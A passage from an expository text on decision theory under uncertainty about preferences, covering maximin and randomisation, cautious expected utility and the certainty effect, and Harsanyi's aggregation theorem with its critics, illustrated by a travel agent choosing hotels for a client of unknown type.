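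Statisticians call such weights least favourable, because under any others the best available average is at least as high. With weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, for example, A averages 5.5. With weights of 0.3, 0 and 0.7, C averages 4.7. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that, for finite lists of options and types, the best guarantee always equals the best average under the least favourable weights:

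max over lotteries p of [min over types t of EUₜ(p)] = min over weights w of [max over lotteries p of Σ wₜEUₜ(p)].

This can be read as a game between the agent and an opponent who wants the client to be unhappy. On the left, the agent announces a lottery and the opponent then picks the type. On the right, the opponent announces weights and the agent then picks the lottery. Neither is worse off for announcing first as long as both can mix. If the agent had to name a single hotel first, the guarantee would be only 4. If the opponent had to name a single type first, the agent could get at least 5, because even type 3 values its favourite hotel at 5.

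A similar result holds for people who are unsure of their future tastes. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, considers someone who chooses a menu of lotteries today and picks one lottery from it later. If the menu contains every mixture of its lotteries, finding the lottery with the best worst case gives the menu the same value as finding the taste under which its best lottery is worth least.

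Maximin does not always select a single lottery. Booking D with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.8 gives (4.6, 6.8, 4.6), while the mixture of A and C gives (4.6, 7.2, 4.6). Both guarantee 4.6, but the mixture of A and C dominates the other. As with B and C, dropping dominated options or using leximin breaks the tie.

### Before and after the draw

The guarantee of 4.6 is an expected utility, which the agent calculates before the draw. After the draw, the client has a room in either A or C, and a type 3 client in A has a utility of 1. If the agent instead found the lowest utility for each hotel and then averaged over the draw, the lottery would score 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7, below the 4 that C guarantees. This method never gives a higher score than averaging first and then taking the lowest result, and randomising can raise the guarantee only if the agent averages first.

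Cerreia-Vioglio defends randomising with the example of someone who is unsure what two outcomes are worth, but knows that one is valuable exactly when the other is not. A pessimist who picks either outcome expects it to be the bad one. Tossing a coin can do no worse than that, and it gives some chance of the good one. This argument assumes that the right type does not depend on how the coin lands, which is a safe assumption for a client who already has definite tastes. However, someone who expects the worst after every toss will still score the lottery at 3.7.

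The agent also has to stick to the result, because an agent free to repeat the draw would never accept one. If the draw selects A, maximin now ranks A (1) below C (4), and if it selects C, maximin ranks C below drawing again (4.6).

### Why maximin violates independence

Maximin ranks C above A, so under independence, mixing each with the same third lottery should not put A's mixture ahead. Let the third lottery be C itself, with a probability of 0.9. Mixing C with C leaves C, which guarantees 4, while mixing A with C gives the lottery that guarantees 4.6. Maximin therefore ranks A's mixture above C's, which violates independence.

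Maximin satisfies convexity, one of Milnor's axioms, so a mixture of two equally good lotteries is never worse than either. Under a single vNM utility function, the mixture would be just as good as each lottery. Under maximin it can be better, because the two lotteries may be worst for different types.

Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, works out which complete rankings of lotteries have this form. He gives conditions under which there is a set U of utility functions such that

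p is at least as good as q exactly when min over u in U of EUᵤ(p) ≥ min over u in U of EUᵤ(q).

The ranking must be complete, transitive, continuous and convex, and it must satisfy independence for mixtures with the best possible outcome.

To see what the second axiom does, suppose the agent could also offer a dream holiday worth 10 to every type. A half chance of A and a half chance of the holiday gives (10, 9.5, 5.5). Replacing A with C gives (7, 8.5, 7.5), which is still better in the worst case, with a minimum of 7 rather than 5.5. The holiday adds 5 points under every type, so it cannot change which type is worst off. Mixing with C can change this, because C's value varies by type, from 4 under type 1 to 7 under type 2.

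The theorem does not give the agent a way to compare the types. Maccheroni starts with a complete ranking and derives the set U, including the relative scales of its members, whereas the travel agent has the utility functions and wants the ranking. Multiplying type 3's utilities by ten, which earlier changed the maximin choice to A, also removes any reason to randomise, because no lottery then guarantees more than A does.

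### The lowest certainty equivalent

When the outcomes are sums of money, we can compare utility functions by a lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is equally good as the lottery under each function. A lottery might have a certainty equivalent of £50 under one function and £25 under another, and rescaling either function would not change these amounts.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, study a chooser who has a set W of utility functions, all of which rank more money above less. The chooser values each lottery at the lowest of its certainty equivalents:

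V(p) = min over v in W of c(p, v), where v(c(p, v)) = EUᵥ(p).

(With infinitely many functions there may be no lowest certainty equivalent, and V(p) is then the greatest lower bound.) For example, someone might think an even chance of $0 or $10,000 could plausibly be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500. Being cautious, they would pay at most $3,500 for it.

The only certainty equivalent of a sure amount is the amount itself, so caution can lower the value of a lottery but never the value of a sure thing. This helps to explain a pattern of choices named after the economist Maurice Allais. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and also between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so someone who maximises expected utility will take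 the 3,000 option both times or the 4,000 option both times. But 80% of people took the sure 3,000, and more than half chose both the sure 3,000 and the 20% chance of 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky called this attraction to sure things the certainty effect.

Two utility functions, −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8, are enough to produce the pattern. Their certainty equivalents are roughly as follows.

| Lottery | First function | Second function | Lower of the two |
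|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

Somebody who used only the first function would take the 3,000 option in both pairs, and somebody who used only the second would take the 4,000 option in both. The cautious chooser takes the sure 3,000 because the first function values the alternative at 2,904. In the other pair, the second function gives the lower value for both lotteries, so the cautious chooser follows its ranking and takes the 20% chance of 4,000.

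Taking the lowest expected utility does not have this effect. If both functions are rescaled so that 0 has a utility of 0 and 4,000 has a utility of 1, the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.8 under both. The sure 3,000 is worth about 0.82 under the first and 0.79 under the second, so its lowest utility is 0.79 and the chooser takes the lottery. Dividing the chances by four divides these numbers by four, so the chooser takes the 4,000 option again. As Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors point out, Maccheroni's rule was not meant to explain the certainty effect. It gives even sure outcomes several values, so they have no advantage over lotteries.

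The rule differs from ordinary expected utility only if no single function in W gives the lowest certainty equivalent for every lottery. If every member were a power function such as √x or x to the power 0.8, the one with the smallest exponent would always give the lowest, and the others would never matter. A chooser whose functions all favour risk will take risks even when judging each lottery by the most pessimistic of them, so caution about tastes does not imply a dislike of risk.

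### Negative certainty independence

The axiom that characterises this rule is negative certainty independence, which Dillenberger introduced in 2010. It requires that if a lottery p is at least as good as a sure amount x, mixing both with any third lottery in the same proportion does not reverse the ranking. Independence requires this for every pair of lotteries, while negative certainty independence requires it only when the less attractive one is a sure amount. So anyone who takes the 80% chance of 4,000 over a sure 3,000 must not prefer the 25% chance of 3,000 to the 20% chance of 4,000, but someone who takes the sure 3,000 may choose either of the smaller chances.

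Suppose a ranking of money lotteries is complete, transitive and continuous, and puts more money above less. It satisfies this axiom if and only if it ranks lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalent over some set W of utility functions.

The rule satisfies the axiom. If the lowest certainty equivalent of p is at least x, then every function in W ranks p at least as high as x. Each function satisfies independence, so it also ranks the mixture containing p at least as high as the mixture containing x. The lowest certainty equivalent of the first mixture is therefore at least as high as that of the second.

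The proof in the other direction constructs W from the chooser's ranking. The comparisons that no mixing reverses form a smaller, usually incomplete ranking that satisfies independence. By the expected multi-utility theorem, this is the unanimity ranking of some set of utility functions, which we call W. Under negative certainty independence, whenever the chooser ranks p at least as high as a sure amount, that comparison belongs to the smaller ranking, so it holds under every function in W. The value of p is therefore the largest sure amount that every function in W ranks no higher than p, which is the lowest of p's certainty equivalents across W.

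The resulting set is essentially unique once we leave out redundant functions and fix the utility of the lowest and highest amounts. A function that is everywhere less risk-averse than one already in W is redundant, because adding it would not change any choices.

### Completing the unanimity ranking

So far the chooser has had a complete ranking. Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors also consider a chooser who can compare some lotteries but not others and eventually has to decide, and they ask how to extend this incomplete ranking. They assume that it meets the conditions of the multi-utility theorem and puts more money above less, so it is a unanimity ranking over some set W of utility functions.

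They define a cautious completion by three conditions:

- It is a complete and transitive ranking that puts more money above less, and every lottery is exactly as good as some sure amount.
- If the incomplete ranking puts p at least as high as q, so does the completion.
- If the incomplete ranking does not put a lottery at least as high as a sure amount, the completion puts the sure amount strictly higher.

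The third condition specifies what the chooser should do when in doubt. They prove that exactly one ranking satisfies all three conditions, the one that orders lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalent over W.

The two functions in the table show why there is only one completion. Both rank the 80% chance of 4,000 at least as high as a sure 2,904 (ignoring rounding), so the completion must too. The first function ranks a sure 2,905 above the lottery, so the functions do not unanimously rank the lottery at least as high, and by the third condition the completion ranks 2,905 strictly higher. The same is true of any sure amount above 2,904. By the first condition, some sure amount is as good as the lottery, and that amount can only be 2,904. The same steps fix the value of every other lottery.

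The third condition only compares lotteries with sure amounts, but together with transitivity it also determines every choice between two lotteries. For example, the utility functions do not all rank a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000 the same way. The condition makes the first exactly as good as a sure 530 and the second exactly as good as a sure 535, so by transitivity the second is better.

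### The same construction for vague beliefs

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues had already proved a similar theorem, for someone with vague beliefs and a known utility function, in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2010). They call a choice objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the chooser that it is wrong. Objective rationality may leave many options unranked, but subjective rationality has to cover every decision.

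In their model, it is objectively rational to choose f over g if f has at least as high an expected utility under every probability distribution in some set. Two axioms connect this to subjective rationality. Consistency means that whatever is objectively rational is also subjectively rational. Caution means that the chooser ranks an option whose consequences do not depend on the unknown facts at least as high as an uncertain option, unless it is objectively rational to choose the uncertain one. If both rankings also meet standard conditions, the subjective ranking must order options by their lowest expected utility over the same set of distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler had characterised this rule in 1989 without mentioning an incomplete ranking. If caution also requires breaking ties in favour of the certain option, the same result holds as long as the subjective ranking is complete,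 transitive and continuous.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened independence so that it applies only to mixtures with constant options, which have the same consequences in every state. An example in the 2010 paper shows why. Suppose f pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, g pays 0 and 1, and the chooser knows nothing about how likely the states are. By symmetry, f and g seem equally good. Mixing f half and half with itself changes nothing, but mixing g half and half with f gives an expected payoff of 1/2 in each state. The chooser can reasonably prefer this second mixture to f, although independence would require indifference. Mixing with a constant option provides no such hedge, because it adds the same amount in every state.

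This is also the main difference between the two problems. When the utility function is known, a sure outcome has the same utility under every probability distribution, but when it is unknown, even a sure outcome such as hotel C has a different utility under each type. Maccheroni's axiom therefore applies only to mixtures with the best outcome. Certainty equivalents give every sure amount of money a single value again, but we then have to measure everything in money.

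### How reasonable is caution?

The cautious completion is unique only because the third condition resolves doubt in favor of the sure amount. If we reverse the condition, so that the chooser takes the lottery unless every function ranks the sure amount at least as high, the same steps lead to the highest certainty equivalent instead of the lowest. We could also average the lowest and highest. The average also agrees with unanimity, since an option that has at least as high a certainty equivalent under every function also has at least as high a minimum and maximum. In the example, averaging gives about 2,965 for the 80% chance of 4,000, 564 for the 25% chance of 3,000 and 559 for the 20% chance of 4,000, so the chooser takes the 3,000 option in both choices. A completion that satisfies independence instead of caution must use a single utility function.

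Gilboa and colleagues consider their version of caution much more demanding than consistency. They acknowledge the common complaint that judging options by their worst case is unreasonable, and suggest that one could keep consistency, drop caution and apply the worst-case rule to a smaller set of distributions.

As with maximin, one extreme function can determine the whole ranking. Adding functions to the set can lower the value of a lottery but never raise it, so people who are less sure of their tastes behave as if they were more averse to risk.

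In the later paper *Caution and Reference Effects*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) reply that the set contains only functions that the person takes seriously, and that these may all be close together. Suppose someone thinks a mug is worth $1.50 but finds anything from $1 to $2 conceivable. They could average each extreme with their best guess, with a weight of 0.8 on the guess and 0.2 on the extreme, and apply caution to the resulting range, $1.40 to $1.60. This is a reasonable reply for someone unsure of their own tastes. It is less helpful for a travel agent who has compiled a list of types from evidence about clients and has no best guess to move them towards.

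Another weakness is that the completion can turn dominance into indifference. The 80% chance of 4,000 is worth a sure 2,904 under one utility function and a sure 3,026 under the other, so it dominates a sure 2,904. But the cautious completion ranks the two equally. The definition allows this because it requires the completion to preserve only "at least as good as", not "better than". Breaking such ties in favour of the dominant option would violate the first condition, because the lottery would then be better than 2,904 but worse than any larger amount, and no sure amount would be exactly as good.

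Caution also requires sure outcomes that every type ranks in the same order. The four hotels are all sure outcomes, so "when in doubt, choose certainty" doesn't help the agent decide between A and C. The agent could instead go back to comparing the lowest amount any type would pay for each hotel. At the earlier rates of £100 per point of utility for type 3 and £10 for the others, the lowest amounts are £90 for A, £40 for B and C, and £60 for D. The agent books A, even though type 3 likes it least, because type 3 would still pay £100 for it, which is more than type 2's £90.

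The choice of measure can also reverse the result. Suppose one function values a mug at $1 and another values it at $2, and the chooser can have either a mug or $1.50. Measured in money, the mug's lowest value is $1, so a cautious chooser takes the $1.50. Measured in mugs, the $1.50 is worth 1.5 mugs under the first function and 0.75 under the second, so its lowest value is 0.75 mugs and the chooser takes the mug. Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors acknowledge that using money is a substantive assumption. A different measure will give the same ranking if its exchange rate with money is certain, as with dollars and euros, but here the chooser is unsure of the rate between mugs and money.

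### Evidence from choices between lotteries

Many experiments have found Allais's pattern when one of the options is certain. More specifically, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues predict that violations of independence should be at least as common when one option is certain as when none is. The evidence mostly supports this. In John Conlisk's 1989 experiment, violations fell from about 50% to about 32% when he replaced the sure option and the other lotteries with ones that gave every prize some probability. Some later studies found that violations disappear when no option is certain.

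However, Kahneman and Tversky had earlier found violations among risky options too. In their experiment, 86% of participants preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, but 73% preferred the 6,000 option when both chances were very small but in the same two-to-one ratio. Cautious expected utility allows this pattern only for people who would also take a sure 3,000 over a 50% chance of 6,000.

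Allais's pattern is also less frequent when the stakes are small. The two functions in the example can explain this. For lotteries with prizes below 1,000, the second function is always more risk-averse, so it alone determines the value and the chooser satisfies independence. Rank-dependent utility, a popular alternative, keeps one utility function but distorts the probabilities. Its distortions depend on the prizes' rank within a lottery, not their size, so it predicts the pattern at any stakes.

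Some findings contradict the theory. At least two studies have reported a reverse certainty effect, in which people who prefer a lottery to a sure amount switch to the safer option once it is no longer certain. Negative certainty independence rules this out. The evidence on convexity is mixed. Cerreia-Vioglio cites a review by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho of twenty experiments on whether people are indifferent to mixing equally good lotteries. Almost all found that people are not, but most of the violations were in the direction that convexity allows in only about half of the experiments. In 2015, Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors knew of no comprehensive test of negative certainty independence itself, although they thought one would be easy to carry out.

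None of this shows that anyone should choose cautiously. If most people's choices follow the rule, a travel agent has some reason to expect that the client's will too. But the client's dislike of uncertain lotteries is different from the agent's uncertainty about the client, and the agent cannot learn how to handle that uncertainty from experiments on the dislike of uncertain lotteries.

### Buying and selling mugs

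The 2024 paper extends the theory from money to bundles of goods. Its main application is the endowment effect, the tendency of people to ask more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it. The usual explanation is that people treat selling as a loss and weigh losses more than gains. Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors instead derive the effect from doubt about what the good is worth.

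Suppose again that a mug is worth $1 under one function and $2 under another, and that a cautious chooser judges each trade by its lower value, measured as a change from what they have now. Buying a mug for z dollars is worth 1 − z or 2 − z. The lower value is 1 − z, so they will pay up to $1. Selling a mug for r dollars is worth r − 1 or r − 2. The lower value is r − 2, so they ask for at least $2. The less favourable value of the mug is the low one when buying and the high one when selling.

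Bewley's rule of keeping the status quo when in doubt would lead to the same two prices, but it gives no guidance when the status quo is no longer available. The cautious chooser can still decide in that case because their ranking of changes is complete.

In this theory, a person can show the endowment effect without disliking even bets. A coin toss to win or lose the same sum is worth nothing under both of the mug functions, so the person in the example is indifferent to it despite the gap between the two prices. For a person to dislike such bets, the functions must differ in how they weigh gains against losses. Suppose one function gives a gain of 16 a utility of 2 and a loss of 16 a utility of −4, while another gives them 4 and −2. The toss has an expected utility of −1 under the first and 1 under the second. Its certainty equivalent is therefore negative under the first, and a cautious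 chooser refuses the bet.

If an excessive weight on losses caused both effects, the same people should show both. According to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, recent experiments found no correlation between them, and a sizable share of participants showed the endowment effect but were indifferent to even bets. The endowment effect is also weaker for familiar goods, and it shrinks or disappears when people get information about a good's value. Both findings fit the idea that the endowment effect comes from uncertainty about value.

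They are not conclusive, because caution about tastes is not the only other explanation. Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick proposed in 2012 that people know what a good is worth to them but also dislike a bad deal, so they won't buy above the market price or sell below it, whatever the good is worth to them. Someone who values a mug at exactly $1 and knows that shops charge $2 will pay up to $1 and ask for at least $2, just like the person who is unsure.

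## Weighted sums of utilities and Harsanyi's theorem

Maximin and the cautious completion ignore how likely each type is, so a single improbable type can decide the choice. A weighted sum can take these probabilities into account. The chooser gives each type t a weight wₜ, usually so that the weights add up to one, and ranks options by

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

In the four-option table, with weights of 1/3 each, A scores 6.67, C and D score 5.33, and B scores 4. If type 3 instead has weight w and the other two types share the rest equally, A scores 9.5 − 8.5w and C scores 5.5 − 0.5w, so C scores higher than A when w exceeds 1/2.

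### Weights as probabilities and as importance

For the travel agent, the weights can be the probabilities of the types, and evidence about the client can change them. Suppose the agent starts with equal probabilities and the client ticks a box marked "no nightlife". If three quarters of type 3 clients tick that box, but only a quarter of the others, the probability of type 3 rises to 0.6. A now scores 4.4 and C scores 5.2, so the agent books C. Dividing a type in two doesn't change the scores, because its probability is divided too.

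For the council, the weights describe how much each resident counts. The council would need a moral reason to give the third resident a weight of 0.6, for example that this resident has been deprived for years. Finding out more about the resident's tastes would not justify that weight.

On either reading, the weights are meaningful only if the types' utilities are on a common scale. Multiplying type 3's utilities by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten. After that change, C has a higher weighted sum than A whenever type 3's probability exceeds 1/11. An agent who knows exactly how common each type is can therefore still choose wrongly if it scales their utilities incorrectly.

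### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Adding up utilities may look like just one method among many. Harsanyi argued in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, that three premises leave no alternative to a weighted sum. For utility types they are:

- Each type's ranking of lotteries satisfies the vNM conditions.
- The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
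- The overall ranking respects unanimity over lotteries. If every type ranks p at least as high as q, so does the overall ranking, and if some type also ranks p strictly higher, so does the overall ranking.

It follows that any vNM utility u₀ for the overall ranking has the form

u₀(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c,

where the weights can all be positive and c is a constant. Harsanyi's original premise was weaker. It required only that the overall ranking be indifferent whenever every type is, which allows zero and negative weights.

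Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs very little mathematics. Suppose Ann and Bob each have utilities from 0 to 1, and write m(a, b) for the overall utility of an outcome worth a to Ann and b to Bob. Since vNM utilities have no natural zero, we can set m(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. The first gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, and the second gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Ann has a half chance of a in both, and Bob has a half chance of b in both, so both are indifferent. By unanimity the overall ranking is indifferent too, and because it follows expected utility,

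½m(a, b) = ½m(a, 0) + ½m(0, b).

So m(a, b) = m(a, 0) + m(0, b). Ann and Bob are also indifferent between (a, 0) for certain and a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise, so m(a, 0) = a × m(1, 0). By the same argument, m(0, b) = b × m(0, 1). Therefore m(a, b) is a weighted sum of their utilities, where Ann's weight is m(1, 0) and Bob's is m(0, 1).

This proof assumes that we can combine any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Bob. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's own proof relied on an assumption of this kind without stating it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) says that Harsanyi's proof contains a mistake, which led later writers to supply various new proofs.

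The assumption fails for our four hotels, but the theorem still holds, and its proof uses the same geometry as that of the expected multi-utility theorem. The non-negative weighted sums of the types' utility functions, plus any constant, form a closed cone. If u₀ lay outside this cone, a flat surface would separate u₀ from it. The numbers describing that surface would give a change in probabilities that lowers the expected value of u₀ without lowering any type's expected utility, which contradicts unanimity.

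The earlier method, which finds each hotel's lowest utility and then averages over the draw, satisfies the vNM conditions and gives A, B, C and D overall utilities of 1, 4, 4 and 3. The only weights that produce these numbers are 1/12, −1/4 and 3/4, with a constant of 5/3. Type 2's weight is negative, so the method must violate unanimity somewhere. It does so when it scores D at 3 and a coin toss between A and C at 2.5, although no type prefers D and type 2 prefers the toss.

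So if the types have vNM utilities and a rule respects unanimity over lotteries but is not a weighted sum, its overall ranking must violate expected utility. Maximin applied to expected utilities, for example, never reverses a unanimous ranking, but it violates independence, as the mixture of A and C showed. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that even when small violations of unanimity are allowed, the overall utility is still close to a weighted sum.

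### What determines the weights

The theorem implies that weights exist but doesn't limit how unequal they can be. A council that gives the third resident 98% of the total weight satisfies all three premises. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves otherwise defends Harsanyi but accepts that he has established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

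Harsanyi compared the weights to subjective probabilities. A rational person acts as if they assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even without enough evidence to do so objectively. He thought that someone who makes moral choices similarly acts as if they could compare people's utilities. On this view, a council that treats the first two residents alike and chooses C over A shows that it gives the third more than half the weight. But this threshold depends on the scale of the utilities. If we had multiplied the third resident's utilities by ten beforehand, the same choice would show only that the third resident's weight was above 1/11.

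Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, determine the weights with an extra axiom. They scale everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 and consider pairs of lotteries between which all but two people are indifferent. If one person's gain equals the other's loss on this scale, the two lotteries must be equally good overall. In our table, type 3 is indifferent between D and a lottery that gives A, B and C with probabilities of 15/38, 16/38 and 7/38. Switching from that lottery to D raises type 1's scaled utility by 4/38 and lowers type 2's by the same amount, so by the axiom D and the lottery are equally good overall.

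The axiom and Harsanyi's premises together single out relative utilitarianism, provided that for each person there is a pair of lotteries such that this person prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent between them. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that choosing the scale is an ethical judgement. The scale treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, whether or not they do.

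### Whether vNM utility measures welfare

Even with agreed weights, it is unclear what the sum measures. The economist Amartya Sen, whose argument John Weymark later formalised, objected that vNM utilities describe how people rank lotteries and may not measure how well off they are. Any increasing transformation of a vNM utility ranks the same lotteries in the same order. If we transform each person's utility differently, the overall ranking is no longer given by a weighted sum of the new numbers.

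Suppose Ann and Bob each rank lotteries by the expected square root of their welfare. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is about 4.5 if both have a welfare of 5, and about 3.2 if one has 10 and the other has 0. The sum therefore favours the equal division. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Classical utilitarianism is indifferent between the two divisions because total welfare is 10 in both.

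Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but consider the theorem important because it connects attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If Ann and Bob should be cautious with their own welfare, the overall ranking should give priority to the worse off. To reach utilitarianism, one also has to assume that a lottery is as good for a person as its expected welfare. An even chance of doubling one's welfare or losing all of it would then be as good as keeping it, which the philosopher John Broome finds implausible at first sight.

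Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen by starting with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. If Ann and Bob's welfare levels are (5, 5), (10, 0) or (0, 10), the utilitarian ranks the three outcomes equally. But if their vNM utilities were the square roots of their welfare, the extended ranking would have to follow a weighted sum of those roots, and no positive weights give all three outcomes the same sum. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, given a sufficiently wide range of possible welfare levels, each person's welfare must be a vNM utility.

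This is a good answer for a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises. But a utilitarian who thinks Ann can reasonably be cautious with her own welfare will reject one of them, most likely unanimity over lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin think objections to the premises are serious, but say they matter only once we stop claiming that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism.

Greaves argues that the dispute is mostly about words. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which one fits through a door, but "twice as big" could still mean twice the side length, surface area or volume. In her view, "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose the vNM scale. Sen would disagree, since he thought introspection could tell us about differences in welfare. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark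 (2005) grants that Broome and Mathias Risse, in a related defence, identify a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think this settles the ethical question.

The travel agent can largely avoid this dispute, because the agent wants to choose as the client would, and vNM utilities describe how each possible client would choose between lotteries. The agent still needs to put these utilities on a common scale, but doesn't need a theory of what makes a client's life go well.

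### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that the overall ranking follows expected utility. Suppose Ann and Bob both want a prize that only one of them can have, and giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin for it is as good as giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

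Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, compares these two options with a third, in which both get a prize or neither does.

| Option | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected total | Lowest expected utility | Expected lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann for certain | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss for one prize | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both or neither | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

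Harsanyi's sum ranks all three options equally. Many people would prefer the toss to "Ann for certain", as Diamond did, and "both or neither" to the toss, because it leaves nobody worse off than anyone else. But judging only people's prospects before the toss cannot distinguish the toss from "both or neither", and judging only the results afterwards cannot distinguish "Ann for certain" from the toss.

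The economist Peter Hammond replied that Diamond's preference leads to inconsistent plans. Once the coin has landed and Ann has won, the council faces the same choice as before and again prefers another toss to giving her the prize. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered that decisions can depend on the past, so the council has no reason to toss again once Bob has had his chance. Broome suggested including fairness in the description of what each person gets. If losing a fair toss is better for Bob than never having had a chance, the first two rows contain different utilities, and expected utility can rank them differently. This saves the axiom, but the axiom rules out less the more freely we may redescribe outcomes.

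The objection is about fairness between people, but the travel agent has only one client, so tossing a coin between A and C is no fairer to that client than booking either one. The agent's only reason to randomise is the worst-case guarantee.

### Judging before and after the risk resolves

Fleurbaey rejects Diamond's preference. He imagines a device that contains the winner's name. If the name is Ann, using the device amounts to giving her the prize. If it is Bob, an impartial evaluator should find that equally good, so it makes no difference whether the evaluator can read the name. For given starting conditions, a coin toss also has a definite winner whose name nobody knows yet. The toss should therefore be as good as "Ann for certain", assuming that Ann was selected fairly. If someone chose her because of her family connections, the toss is better.

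More generally, Fleurbaey thinks an evaluator should, whenever possible, judge the way someone who knew the result would. Before the toss, Ann and Bob each hope for the prize, but the evaluator knows that one will be disappointed. With "both or neither", the evaluator knows no more than they do and should rely on their expectations. Someone who thinks a fair chance is valuable in itself, even to the person who loses, can still reject this argument.

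Under the criterion he defends, we first find, for each possible result, the utility level that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. We then take the expected value of these levels. To find each level we could, for example, average the square roots of the two utilities and square that average. This gives (1, 0) a level of 0.25, so "Ann for certain" and the toss both score 0.25, while "both or neither" scores 0.5.

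This ranking satisfies expected utility but violates unanimity over lotteries. If the chance of both winning fell to 45%, "both or neither" would score 0.45 and still rank above the toss, although Ann and Bob would both prefer the toss. Fleurbaey accepts this because he thinks their preference comes from not knowing who will win.

In *Fair management of social risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) keep expected utility and apply unanimity only where there is no risk or where everyone is certain to end up equally well off. They also require that the ranking of risk-free outcomes not depend on people's attitudes to risk. Under mild further assumptions, the ranking of risk-free outcomes must then be maximin.

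If 0 means death, a dislike of unequal results favours a 50% chance that two people die over the certain death of one. Fleurbaey cites the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's observation that many people prefer the one certain death, because they want to avoid catastrophes. The economist Thomas Schelling noted that people are often more willing to rescue someone in immediate danger than to prevent a larger number of future deaths. Minimising expected deaths favours prevention, but concern for whoever has the worst prospects can favour the rescue.

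### Aggregating incomplete preferences

Harsanyi's premises also require complete rankings. Danan and colleagues drop this requirement for individuals and for the overall ranking. Each person i then has a set Uᵢ of utility functions, and the overall ranking has a set U₀. Unanimity now means that whenever every function in every Uᵢ ranks p at least as high as q, so does every function in U₀.

They prove that, given a technical condition on the sets, this holds if and only if every function in U₀ is a constant plus a weighted sum, with non-negative weights, of one function from each person's set.

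For example, suppose the council knows the three residents' utilities exactly but cannot agree on the third resident's weight. Its members all put that weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and split the rest equally between the other two residents. C scores higher than D at every weight in this range, so the council can rule out D. A scores higher than C when the weight is below 0.5 and lower when it is above 0.5, so the council cannot rank those two. The residents' unanimity ranking alone would not have ruled out D in favour of C.

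One of their examples shows why the form of unanimity matters. The first person has one utility function, and the second has two, a and b, along with all their weighted averages.

| Utility function | Outcome x | Outcome y | Outcome z | Outcome w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2, function a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2, function b | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

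No two different lotteries leave both people indifferent, so the overall ranking respects unanimous indifference. But the overall function is not a weighted sum of person 1's function and any one of person 2's functions. The values at y, z and w force both weights to be 1 and the constant to be 0. Person 2's function would then need to be 3 at x for the sum to reach 4, but all of person 2's functions lie between −1 and 1. The overall function is person 1's function plus 2a − b, so it gives one of person 2's functions a positive weight and another a negative weight.

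The stronger form of unanimity rules this out. Moving from an even chance of x or w to an even chance of y or z makes no difference to person 1 or under function a and is an improvement under b, yet it lowers the overall utility from 2 to 1.

The overall ranking can be complete even when nobody's own preferences are, or as incomplete as the unanimity ranking itself. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) argues that these rules overlook some natural unanimity conditions and characterises rules that satisfy them. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) drops continuity as well as completeness and still obtains a form of total expected utility, though the utilities may then have to be matrices of numbers.

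### When people also disagree about facts

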